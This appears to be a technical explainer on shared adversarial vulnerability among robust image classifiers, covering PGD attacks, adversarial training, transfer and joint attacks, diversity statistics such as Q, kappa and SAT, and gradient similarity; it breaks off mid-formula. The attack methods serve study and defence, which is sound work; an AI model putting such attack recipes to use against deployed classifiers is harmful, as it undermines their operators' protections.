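# Diversity among adversarially robust classifiers, and whether shared vulnerability can be measured

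## What it means for two robust classifiers to share a vulnerability

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. Researchers have spent most of a decade training classifiers to resist such changes. These classifiers are called robust, though they still mislabel some altered pictures, less often than ordinary classifiers do.

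When an attacker fools one robust classifier, a second may catch the error or go wrong on the same picture. Which of these happens determines how much the second classifier adds. This matters to anyone who runs two classifiers side by side, or who keeps one private while similar ones are public. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that once someone breaks one defence, the whole family of defences built along the same lines may be open to the same attack.

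### Attack and defence on a single picture

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier f receives it as a list x of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns x into ten confidence scores that add up to one, and returns the label with the highest score. Its loss, L(x, y), measures how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the score for y, so for a picture of a cat, a cat score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a cat score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

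Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), a vector of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases.

An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation δ stays within a fixed budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation has to be small because a large one could replace the object in the picture, which would make the test pointless. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 levels, though all of them may change at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, typically to 0.5. A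 perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which helps explain why *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

The standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss in small repeated steps:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

At each step the attacker computes the input gradient at the current picture, keeps only its signs, moves each value up or down accordingly by a small amount α, and clips the result back into the budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives this update under an older name, the basic iterative method; PGD now usually adds a random starting point. That study set α to 0.15 of the budget and took 20 steps when the attacker had full access to the classifier. With a budget of 8/255, each step is 1.2 levels,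 so 20 steps could move a value three times the permitted distance without clipping.

PGD needs the classifier's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. An attacker who cannot see the target's parameters or gradients must use a black-box attack.

Adversarial training turns the same procedure into a defence. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) recounts how Madry and colleagues posed it as a min-max problem, with θ standing for the network's parameters:

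min over θ of the average, over pictures (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause, and the trainer tries to minimize it. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, and repeats. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a network that resists it may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

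RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, which for most entries is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods. In its CIFAR-10 table, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. The network from Madry and colleagues' work keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack. The current leader gets 93.68% of clean images right and 73.71% under attack. It therefore fails on about 26 of every 100 images under attack, including about six that it misclassifies even without an attack.

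That leader dates from 2024, and Bunzel found none newer when reviewing all 98 robust classifiers in this table in 2026. Their mean accuracy under attack was 53.44%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top RobustBench entry gets 42.66% right under attack. All these figures are upper limits, since a stronger attack can only lower them. So "robust" means a lower failure rate, and every robust classifier still has many failures that another could share.

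### Co-vulnerability, common perturbations and transfer

Suppose a second robust classifier also fails on about a quarter of images under attack. It might fail on the same images as the first or on different ones, and even on the same images, different perturbations might fool it. "Shared vulnerability" can mean three things here, which can be distinguished using notation from *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023). For a given image and perturbation budget, let S₁ be the set of all permitted perturbations that fool classifier f₁, and S₂ the set of those that fool f₂.

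Two classifiers are co-vulnerable at a picture if an attacker can fool each of them there, perhaps in different ways:

S₁ ≠ ∅ and S₂ ≠ ∅

They have a common perturbation if a single change fools both at once:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅

Transfer brings in a particular attack. Let δ₁ be the perturbation that some method, say PGD, builds using f₁ alone. Here f₁ is the surrogate and f₂ the target, and the attack transfers if

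δ₁ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂

For a fixed picture and budget, a transferred success implies a common perturbation, because δ₁ lies in both sets and so they overlap. A common perturbation in turn implies co-vulnerability, because sets that overlap cannot be empty. Over a whole dataset, the share of pictures on which an attack transfers is therefore at most the share with a common perturbation, which is at most the share on which the classifiers are co-vulnerable.

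Neither implication holds in reverse. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The input is a single number, x = 0, with correct label −1, and the attacker may move it by at most 1 in either direction. The two classifiers return the signs of f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2. Both are correct at 0, where each function equals −1/2. f₁ errs only when x ≤ −1/2, and f₂ only when x ≥ 1/2. The classifiers are co-vulnerable because the attacker can fool f₁ by moving the input to −1 or f₂ by moving it to +1, but no single move fools both.

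A small change to the example shows that a common perturbation can exist even when an attack on one classifier doesn't transfer to the other. Suppose f₁ also errs beyond +0.8, while its loss around 0 still rises to the left. A move to +0.9 now fools both classifiers, so a common perturbation exists. PGD against f₁ misses it because the gradient at 0 points left and the attack ends at −1, where f₂ gives the correct label. PGD against f₂ goes right, ends at +1, and fools f₁ as well. Transfer can therefore succeed from f₂ to f₁ and fail from f₁ to f₂, whereas co-vulnerability and common perturbations are symmetric.

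The example also shows that a failed transfer rules out only one perturbation, and others may still work. A white-box attack can also miss adversarial examples. One RobustBench entry, made by adding a block of layers to an existing robust network, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% once the evaluation included perturbations built against the existing network. The transferred perturbations therefore succeeded on about 7% of images where the direct attack had failed. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, where a classifier's gradients mislead the attack and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

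Published transfer rates do not all count the same event. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers to share fewer adversarial examples, counts an untargeted transfer only when both classifiers label the clean picture correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. This matches the definition above, apart from the clean-picture requirement, which is a sensible addition. Wang and colleagues also use only pictures that every system under comparison labels correctly, but their success rate counts errors by the target alone. It would therefore include a perturbation that fooled the target but not the surrogate, which shows only that the target is vulnerable. The difference may be minor when the attack nearly always fools the surrogate, but attacks on robust surrogates often fail.

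### Which meaning matters to whom

In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, the attacker has full access to one surrogate model, perhaps a public one trained by the same recipe, but cannot even query the target, so the attack must transfer from the surrogate. A perturbation that fools both models is useless to this attacker unless it can be found from the surrogate. A defender who faces only this attacker can therefore be safe in practice even when many such perturbations exist. Transfer can also look rare because the target is hard to fool by any method, so Wang and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target.

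An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble, a set of classifiers whose outputs the defender combines into one answer, can search directly for a shared weakness instead of attacking one member and hoping the others are fooled too. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes such an attack. In its simplest version, the attack goes through the members in turn. For each member, it takes the current perturbation, adds a push strong enough to fool that member, rescales the result to the budget, and keeps it only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise.

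How much an attacker gains from a common perturbation depends on how the defender combines the classifiers' answers. If the defender raises an alarm whenever two classifiers disagree, the attacker needs a perturbation that fools both into the same wrong label. If the defender averages their scores, one badly fooled classifier can be enough to make the result wrong, while two classifiers fooled into different wrong labels may average out to the right one. The simplest case is an ensemble that picks one member at random for each picture. A perturbation that fools only one member works only when that member is picked, while one that fools every member always works.

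For two classifiers Dbouk and Shanbhag worked this case out exactly. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' failure rates under attack, and let p be the share of pictures on which they are co-vulnerable with no common perturbation, as in the example on the number line. If p is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the best policy is to pick each classifier half the time, and the ensemble's failure rate is

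½ (η₁ + η₂ − p)

Let p be the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool each of two classifiers, but not both with the same perturbation. Suppose an ensemble picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. It fails less often than the better classifier alone only if p is larger than the difference between their failure rates. If both classifiers fail on 30% of pictures, the ensemble fails on 30% when p is zero, 25% when p is 10%, and 15% when p is 30%, which is the lowest rate two such classifiers can reach.

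If two classifiers fail on entirely different pictures, p = 0 and picking between them at random does not help, because the attacker still succeeds on each picture whenever the vulnerable classifier is picked. Random selection helps only on pictures where each classifier can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of classifiers. The ensemble's failure rate equals its members' average failure rate minus a gap averaged over pictures. For each picture, the gap is the share of members that an attacker can fool with separate perturbations minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. Dbouk and Shanbhag doubt that p gets large in practice, because perturbations tend to transfer between classifiers.

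Co-vulnerability sets an upper limit on how often any attack can fool both classifiers at once, though it doesn't directly help either attacker. Measuring it takes fairly little compute, since an evaluator can attack each classifier separately and count the pictures on which both attacks succeed.

Estimating any of these three quantities takes a full round of attacks, and the estimates are only as good as the attacks, so comparing the classifiers themselves is an appealing alternative. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures that compare networks' outputs or their internal activations, and cautions that two networks can be similar by one kind of measure and different by the other. The leading candidate for measuring shared vulnerability is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between two classifiers' input gradients at the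 same image, usually averaged over a dataset.

Researchers can take three views of whether gradient similarity measures shared vulnerability. The most confident view is that it does, because when two classifiers' loss gradients point the same way, a small step that raises one loss also raises the other. A more guarded view, which *TRS* supports with a proof, is that it measures only part of shared vulnerability, since classifiers whose gradients are at right angles can still be fooled by the same perturbations unless those gradients also change slowly as the image changes. The most sceptical view is that no score computed from gradients can replace actual attacks, and that the only way to learn whether two classifiers fail together is to try to make them.

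## Counting shared failures directly

A perturbation that fools two classifiers at once is easy to verify. The check consists of measuring the perturbation's size, running both classifiers on the altered picture and comparing their answers with the correct label. It works even for classifiers without usable gradients, and it doesn't require an explanation of why they fail. This ease of verification is the main argument for the view that only attacks reveal shared vulnerability. The statistics for counting shared failures come from the easier problem of measuring how much two classifiers' ordinary mistakes overlap.

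### Overlap on unaltered pictures

Engineers who combine several classifiers want them to make different mistakes, so that one can correct another. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten statistics for this kind of diversity, which had no generally accepted formal definition. Four of the ten compare classifiers in pairs, and they need only a record of which pictures each classifier got right. For classifiers A and B and n test pictures, let a be the number that both get right, b the number that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and d the number that both get wrong. Then

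agreement rate = (a + d) / n

double-fault rate = d / n

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

The double-fault rate is the fraction of pictures that both classifiers get wrong. Q ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when the two classifiers' mistakes are statistically independent and positive when they tend to occur on the same pictures.

The agreement rate is the easiest of these to misread, because two accurate classifiers agree most of the time however their mistakes are related. Suppose each is right on 95% of pictures and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures and both wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% by chance. An observed agreement of 91% is therefore little evidence that they are alike, since it means B is wrong on only a tenth of the pictures A gets wrong. For two classifiers that are each right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 52%, and 91%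 would be a striking result.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. An agreement rate of 91% gives a kappa of 0.05 for the two classifiers with 95% accuracy and 0.81 for the two with 60%.

Published kappas can differ in what they count as agreement. Klabunde and colleagues define kappa by comparing the labels themselves, so if one classifier calls a cat a dog and another calls it a frog, they disagree. Kuncheva (2013), in *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles*, computes kappa from the table of right and wrong answers, so the same two mistakes count as agreement. Her version suits shared failure better, because a defender usually loses whether or not the wrong labels match. She also derives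 a lower bound on kappa, which matters for accurate classifiers because they make too few mistakes for kappa to fall far below zero. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy and no mistakes in common have a kappa of only −0.05. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies a chance-adjusted measure of agreement to language models.

These statistics are computed on unaltered pictures, but an attacker alters them. The two classifiers on the number line in the previous section both classified the unaltered input correctly. Two classifiers that a single push could fool together would also classify it correctly, so the two pairs would have identical clean records. To tell such pairs apart, an evaluator has to fill in the same table with the results of attacks.

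### The same table under attack

In an invented example, A and B both label the same 100 pictures correctly. An evaluator attacks each classifier separately, with full access to it and the same perturbation budget. The attacks fool A on 40 pictures and B on 50, and both attacks succeed on 35.

| | Attack on B succeeds | Attack on B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A succeeds** | 35 | 5 |
| **Attack on A fails** | 15 | 45 |

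If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 40% of 50, or 20 pictures, but the evaluator found 35. Q is (35 × 45 − 5 × 15) / (35 × 45 + 5 × 15) = 0.91. The observed agreement is 80% and the chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is 0.60.

Q and kappa differ because Q reaches 1 as soon as one of the two disagreement cells is empty, even if the other is large. If, out of 100 pictures, attacks fooled A on only 5 and B on those 5 and 45 others, Q would be 1 and kappa 0.10. Q would be 1 because every failure of A is also a failure of B, while kappa would be low because the two classifiers differ on 45 pictures.

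Neither score shows why the failures coincide. Some pictures are hard for almost any classifier, perhaps because the object is small or half hidden. Suppose 50 of the 100 pictures are hard. The attacks fool A on 36 hard pictures and 4 easy ones, and B on 45 hard pictures and 5 easy ones. Even if the failures are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 36 × 45 / 50 + 4 × 5 / 50, or about 33 pictures. That is close to the observed 35, even without any special similarity between A and B. The overlap still hurts a defender who relies on both, but a third classifier would probably fail on the same pictures, so replacing B would not help much.

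All of this concerns co-vulnerability, since the evaluator has used a different perturbation for each classifier. To find common perturbations, the evaluator needs a joint attack, such as PGD that at each step raises whichever of the two losses is lower. Suppose that for 25 of the 35 pictures, this attack finds a single perturbation that fools both classifiers. Finally, the evaluator tests the perturbations built against A alone on B, and finds that they fool both classifiers on 12 pictures.

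To get the normalised transfer rate, Wang and colleagues divide that last count by the 50 pictures on which a white-box attack fools B, which gives 12 / 50 = 0.24. An attacker who can see only A does about a quarter as well against B as one who can see B.

| Result | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Both separate attacks succeed | 35 of 100 | How often both classifiers have a weakness near the same picture |
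| Q | 0.91 | Whether failures fall on the same pictures more than chance predicts |
| Kappa | 0.60 | How far the classifiers agree, beyond chance, on which pictures withstand attack |
| Joint attack succeeds | 25 of 100 | How often one perturbation fools both |
| Attack built on A fools B | 12 of 100 | What an attacker who can see only A achieves against B |
| Normalised transfer rate | 0.24 | How close that attacker comes to one with full access to B |

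Which row matters depends on the deployment. If the operator keeps B private while A is public, the relevant count is 12. If the operator raises an alarm whenever A and B disagree, the relevant count is at most 25, since the two wrong labels must also match. If the operator picks A or B at random for each picture, what matters is the difference between 35 and 25, which is 10 pictures. By the formula of Dbouk and Shanbhag in the previous section, the random choice fails on ½ (40 + 50 − 10) = 40% of pictures, the same as A alone. If a better joint attack found a common perturbation on even one of those 10 pictures, the operator would do better to use A alone.

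### Similarity by Attack Transferability

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer counts as a general measure of similarity between networks and applied it to 69 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Modern networks give such similar answers on clean ImageNet pictures that comparing those answers is not very informative. The networks may still differ in their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible pictures where the label changes. Nobody can compute these boundaries in full for a large network, but an adversarial example lies just across one of them. If an adversarial example made for network A also crosses network B's boundary, the two boundaries probably run close together there.

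Let T(A→B) be the share of pictures on which an attack built on A fools B, counted only over pictures that both classifiers label correctly when clean. Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT) is the logarithm of the average transfer rate in the two directions, expressed as a percentage:

SAT(A, B) = log max{ εₛ, 100 × ½ [T(A→B) + T(B→A)] }

The small constant εₛ keeps the logarithm defined when no attacks transfer, and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The highest possible score is log 100, about 4.6. In the invented example, suppose attacks built on B fool A on 18 pictures. The average of 12 and 18 is 15, so the score is log 15, or 2.71.

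Hwang and colleagues attacked 5,000 images with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. They chose only networks with clean accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that gaps in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences in vulnerability. They also excluded networks trained in unusual ways, such as with extra data. The average score over all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%.

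To find out which design choices separated the networks, they described each network by 13 components and fitted a statistical model that predicted a pair's score from the components that differed between the two networks. They then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network mattered most. The types were convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters; transformers, which let distant patches of the picture influence one another directly; and a few alternatives. The design of the input layer also mattered a good deal. Finer choices, such as efficient variants of the convolution operation, had little effect.

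Retraining the same design made much less difference than changing the design. Copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that started from different random parameters had an average score of 4.23, a transfer rate of about 69%. This suggests that retraining a network from a new random start is unlikely to provide a useful second opinion. Varying the learning rate and similar settings lowered the score only to 4.05. Varying the training regime, including how the training pictures were altered and the form of supervision, lowered it to 3.27, or about 26%. A small transformer showed much the same pattern.

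The measure also takes fairly little computation. The evaluator generates one set of attacked pictures for each network and tests it on all the others, whereas a joint attack would need a separate run for each of the 2,346 pairs. Because it attacks only one network at a time, SAT misses common perturbations that only a joint search would find.

It is hard to check how well SAT tracks shared vulnerability, because no independent measure of the true similarity exists. Hwang and colleagues checked it indirectly, by averaging the outputs of two networks and measuring how much this reduced their error on clean pictures. Less similar pairs improved more. Hwang and colleagues call the correlation of −0.32 strong, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between pairs. The test also didn't include an attack on the ensemble, so the result supports SAT more as a measure of general diversity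 than as a measure of what an attacker could exploit.

SAT assumes that an attack almost always succeeds on the network it was built against, so a network compared with itself scores close to log 100. Adversarial training can break this assumption, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, so the score needs more care when applied to robust classifiers. In an appendix, they compare five adversarially trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and report an average score of 3.15, slightly below the 3.27 for ImageNet networks with different training regimes. They conclude that changing the adversarial training method makes networks differ about as much as changing the ordinary training method does.

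The comparison is weaker than it looks, even apart from the change of dataset. A SAT score of 3.15 is a transfer rate of about 23%. Dividing by the white-box attack's success rate gives a normalised rate of about 0.23 for an ordinary network, which the attack fools almost every time, but 0.46 for a robust network that it fools on half of all pictures. The same SAT score can therefore mean twice as much shared vulnerability, relative to how often the network can be fooled at all.

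### How the attack and the budget change the count

The count of shared failures also depends on the attack, the budget and the direction of transfer as much as on the two classifiers, and no formula removes this dependence. Wang and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They used 500 ImageNet-style pictures and four standard classifiers (ones without adversarial training): two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they measured how often several attacks fooled the other three. The table gives the averages for plain PGD and for OPS, an attack designed specifically to transfer.

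| Attacker's goal and budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The classifiers are the same in every cell. Both attacks fooled the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every setting, so the low figures don't come from attacks that failed there. At 16/255, an evaluator who tried only PGD would have concluded that ResNet-50 shares few weaknesses with the other three classifiers, even though OPS could find common perturbations for most pictures.

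The choice of surrogate matters as much. When Wang and colleagues replaced the standard ResNet-50 with a robust Swin-B, plain PGD at 16/255 fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time instead of 6.2%. The two averages cover slightly different targets, and the higher one includes a standard Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the robust surrogate. But on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, which appear in both averages, the rates are about 70% with the robust surrogate and 6% with the standard one, so the difference in targets explains little of the gap.

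Wang and colleagues suspect that a budget of 16/255 is large enough to damage the content of a picture, so that classifiers fail on it without sharing any particular weakness. For example, most classifiers are likely to misclassify a cat if a smudge hides its face. But the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbations from ResNet-50 had the same budget and mostly failed to cause errors. If damage is responsible, attacks on robust classifiers must produce a kind of damage that attacks on standard ones do not.

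The distinction makes no practical difference to an operator whose attacker really has a budget of 16/255, because the perturbation fools both classifiers whatever the reason. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether two particular classifiers are alike, and the controls that Wang and colleagues propose help answer that question.

Their main control is a small budget of 4/255, which makes a perturbation less likely to destroy anything a classifier needs. At this budget, PGD transfer from the standard ResNet-50 falls from 6.2% to 2.8%. The nearest comparison for a robust surrogate at this budget is a robust ResNet-50 attacking a standard one. PGD transfers on 5.6% of pictures in that case, far below the 78.5% at the larger budget, but the two figures are for different networks.

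A second control is the targeted attack, in which the attacker must make the classifier return one chosen wrong label. General damage may well push two classifiers into error, but it seldom pushes both towards the chosen label. At 4/255 the test is too demanding to distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones, because nearly every rate is zero. Wang and colleagues recommend it only at 16/255.

They use only pictures that all the systems label correctly before the attack, so that a target that was already wrong doesn't count as a success for the attacker. But each added system removes the pictures it mislabels, and those that remain are easier to classify and probably harder to attack. SAT applies the rule to each pair of systems separately, which discards fewer pictures, but two scores may then be based on different sets.

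Finally, they compare a robust and a standard classifier with the same architecture, to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. At 4/255, PGD images made against the standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust one in 2 of 500 cases (0.4%). Images made against the robust one fooled the standard one in 28 (5.6%). Sharing an architecture therefore does not guarantee transfer, which fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that the training regime matters even when the architecture stays the same.

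For the same pair, the raw transfer rates in the two directions differ by a factor of 14. This is partly because the robust network is hard to fool by any method. A white-box attack succeeds on it only 32.2% of the time, against 100% for the standard network. Correcting for this gives normalised rates of 0.012 and 0.056, which still differ by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging the two directions, as SAT does, would hide this asymmetry. An operator who wants to know whether a public classifier endangers a private one needs the transfer rate from the public classifier to the private one.

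Counts of this kind may still be good enough for ranking pairs. On eight of their networks, Hwang and colleagues compared the SAT scores from PGD with those from AutoAttack and found a correlation of 0.98. Attacks designed to transfer gave similar results. In Wang and colleagues' results at 16/255, OPS fooled the three targets roughly ten to twenty times as often as PGD did, but the order of the targets was the same, with both attacks transferring best to ConvNeXt-B and worst to ViT-B. It is less certain that rankings would be as stable among robust classifiers, where attacks fail more often and for more varied reasons.

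The most serious weakness of counting is that a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. In the example of 100 pictures, the counts of 35, 25 and 12 are therefore minimums. Better attacks can raise them but never lower them, as long as the evaluator keeps the earlier successes.

Scores computed from the counts lack even this property. Suppose a stronger attack on B succeeds on 60 pictures instead of 50, and A also fails on only one of the ten additional pictures. Shared failures rise from 35 to 36, but kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.46. The normalised transfer rate also falls, from 0.24 to 0.20, although an attacker who sees only A succeeds as often as before. If a report gives a kappa or a normalised rate without the underlying counts, the reader cannot tell whether the classifiers are less alike or the attack on one of them was stronger.

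The normalised rate can exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also attacked systems that answer questions about pictures, each built on a different robust image encoder, the network that turns the picture into numbers for a language model. At 16/255, a direct attack with full access to one system succeeded 33.2% of the time, while perturbations built against another system, with no access to the first, fooled it 34.8% of the time. The direct attack had therefore missed perturbations that worked, which made the denominator of the normalised rate too small. The simplest remedy is to try every available perturbation on every classifier and count a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. This takes more computation but gives a better lower bound on the failure rate.

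## Gradient similarity as a measure, and how it is computed over a dataset

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two classifiers' input gradients. Computing it requires no attack, whereas a count of shared failures depends on which attack the evaluator ran. The measure is justified because a smooth loss function is almost linear in the input close to any image, so the gradient there determines how much any small perturbation raises the loss.

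### The local linear argument

Let g₁ be the surrogate's input gradient at a picture x and g₂ the target's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by approximately

L₂(x + δ) − L₂(x) ≈ δ · g₂

where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two vectors value by value and add up the results. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this implies for a transferred attack. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, an attacker who sees only the surrogate does best to spend the whole budget in the direction of g₁. That raises the target's loss by

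ε (g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₁‖ = ε ‖g₂‖ cos(g₁, g₂)

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the target, would follow g₂ instead and raise the target's loss by ε‖g₂‖. The ratio of the transferred attack's increase to this one is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the gradient similarity is 0.25, the transferred attack raises the target's loss a quarter as much as a white-box attack would.

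Suppose the target gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.9 for "cat", the loss gradient has length 4, and the budget is 0.5. If the straight-line approximation held over the whole budget, a white-box attack would add 2 to the loss and lower the cat score to about 0.12, which would almost certainly change the predicted label. With a cosine of 0.25, the transferred attack would add only 0.5 to the loss and lower the score to about 0.55, so the label would still be "cat". A quarter of the loss increase can therefore be too little to change the label on one picture, though it might be enough on another where the target was less confident.

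Cosine similarity measures the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients but leaves out the length of the target's gradient, which matters as much. Demontis and colleagues treat this length as a separate factor, along with how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. The omission is important for robust classifiers because one whose loss rises slowly in every direction may resist a well-aligned perturbation that would fool an ordinary classifier.

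For linear classifiers, the gradient of the raw score is the same everywhere, so the argument doesn't depend on a small budget. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) contains a theorem that relates attack transfer between linear models to their similarity. Neural networks are only locally linear, and the argument's main weakness is that it depends on how far this linearity extends.

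Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best small step is ε · sign(g₁). The ratio then becomes

sign(g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₂‖₁

where ‖g₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g₂. To compute it, weight each colour value by the size of the target's gradient there, then subtract the weight on which the two signs disagree from the weight on which they agree. Unlike the cosine, this ratio depends on the direction of transfer. Take an input of only two values, with g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (1, −3). The cosine is zero. A step built on the second classifier still raises the first one's loss by half as much as a white-box step would, while a step built on the first lowers the second one's loss. Researchers often use the plain cosine for ℓ∞ attacks anyway.

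Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, consider how two classifiers' outputs change when tiny Gaussian noise is added to an input. As the noise shrinks, the correlation between the two changes approaches the cosine of the angle between the outputs' gradients. At a cosine of zero, the changes are statistically independent. Gradient similarity is therefore a local counterpart to Q and kappa.

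### From gradients to a score

Wang and colleagues give the standard recipe. The evaluator chooses n labelled pictures and, for each picture and classifier, runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the input gradient. A CIFAR-10 gradient has the shape of the picture, so the evaluator flattens it into a list of 3,072 numbers and divides it by its Euclidean length. The inner product of two such lists is their cosine, and the score for a pair of classifiers is the average over pictures:

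S(1, 2) = (1/n) Σₜ cos( g₁(xₜ), g₂(xₜ) )

Dividing by the length stops a few pictures with very large gradients from dominating the average.

With more than two classifiers there is a cosine for every pair. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, summarise them by the largest one, which they call coherence:

coherence = max over pairs a ≠ b of cos(gₐ, g_b)

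They wanted to train ensembles to have low coherence, but a maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent because it responds only to the worst pair and has kinks where one pair overtakes another. They therefore replaced it with a smooth stand-in, the Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs a < b

Suppose the gradients of three classifiers have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at a given image. The coherence is the largest of these, 0.5. Their exponentials are 1.105, 1.221 and 1.649, which add up to 3.975, so GAL is log 3.975 = 1.38.

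GAL and coherence are on different scales. Even if all three gradients were at right angles, GAL would be log 3, or 1.10, and for five classifiers, which form ten pairs, it would be 2.30. GAL values are therefore comparable only between ensembles of the same size. GAL also smooths the maximum heavily. In the example, the penalty acts on the three cosines with weights of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, whereas the true maximum would put all the weight on the last. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, GAL behaves more like an average that gives slightly more weight to the worst pair.

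The baseline for judging a similarity score is the cosine between two independent random directions. In d dimensions, this cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the standard deviation is 0.018, so a cosine of 0.1 at a single image is more than five standard deviations above zero. For ImageNet networks that take 224 × 224 pixel images, the standard deviation is under 0.003.

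Neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradient values, especially in robust classifiers. Real gradients therefore have fewer ways to vary than random directions, which widens the spread of their similarities. A more realistic baseline compares one classifier's gradient at one picture with the other's gradient at a different picture.

The similarity between classifiers that were not trained to differ provides a baseline. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect separately trained networks to have roughly orthogonal gradients. *FlyHack* (2026), which compares models of the fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks, fits that expectation fairly well. It reports a mean cosine of −0.08 between copies of the same convolutional network trained from different random starts, though it had only a few such pairs. Ross and colleagues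 instead found nearly parallel gradients when they retrained networks from random starts on small tabular datasets. The average squared cosine was about 0.9 on one dataset and rounded to 1 on the other four. The same score could therefore be high relative to the baseline for one kind of data and low for another.

### Choices that change the answer

Evaluators can apply this recipe in ways that give quite different numbers for the same classifiers. One choice is whether to use the pictures the classifiers were trained on. For the usual loss, the input gradient is

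∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓzₖ

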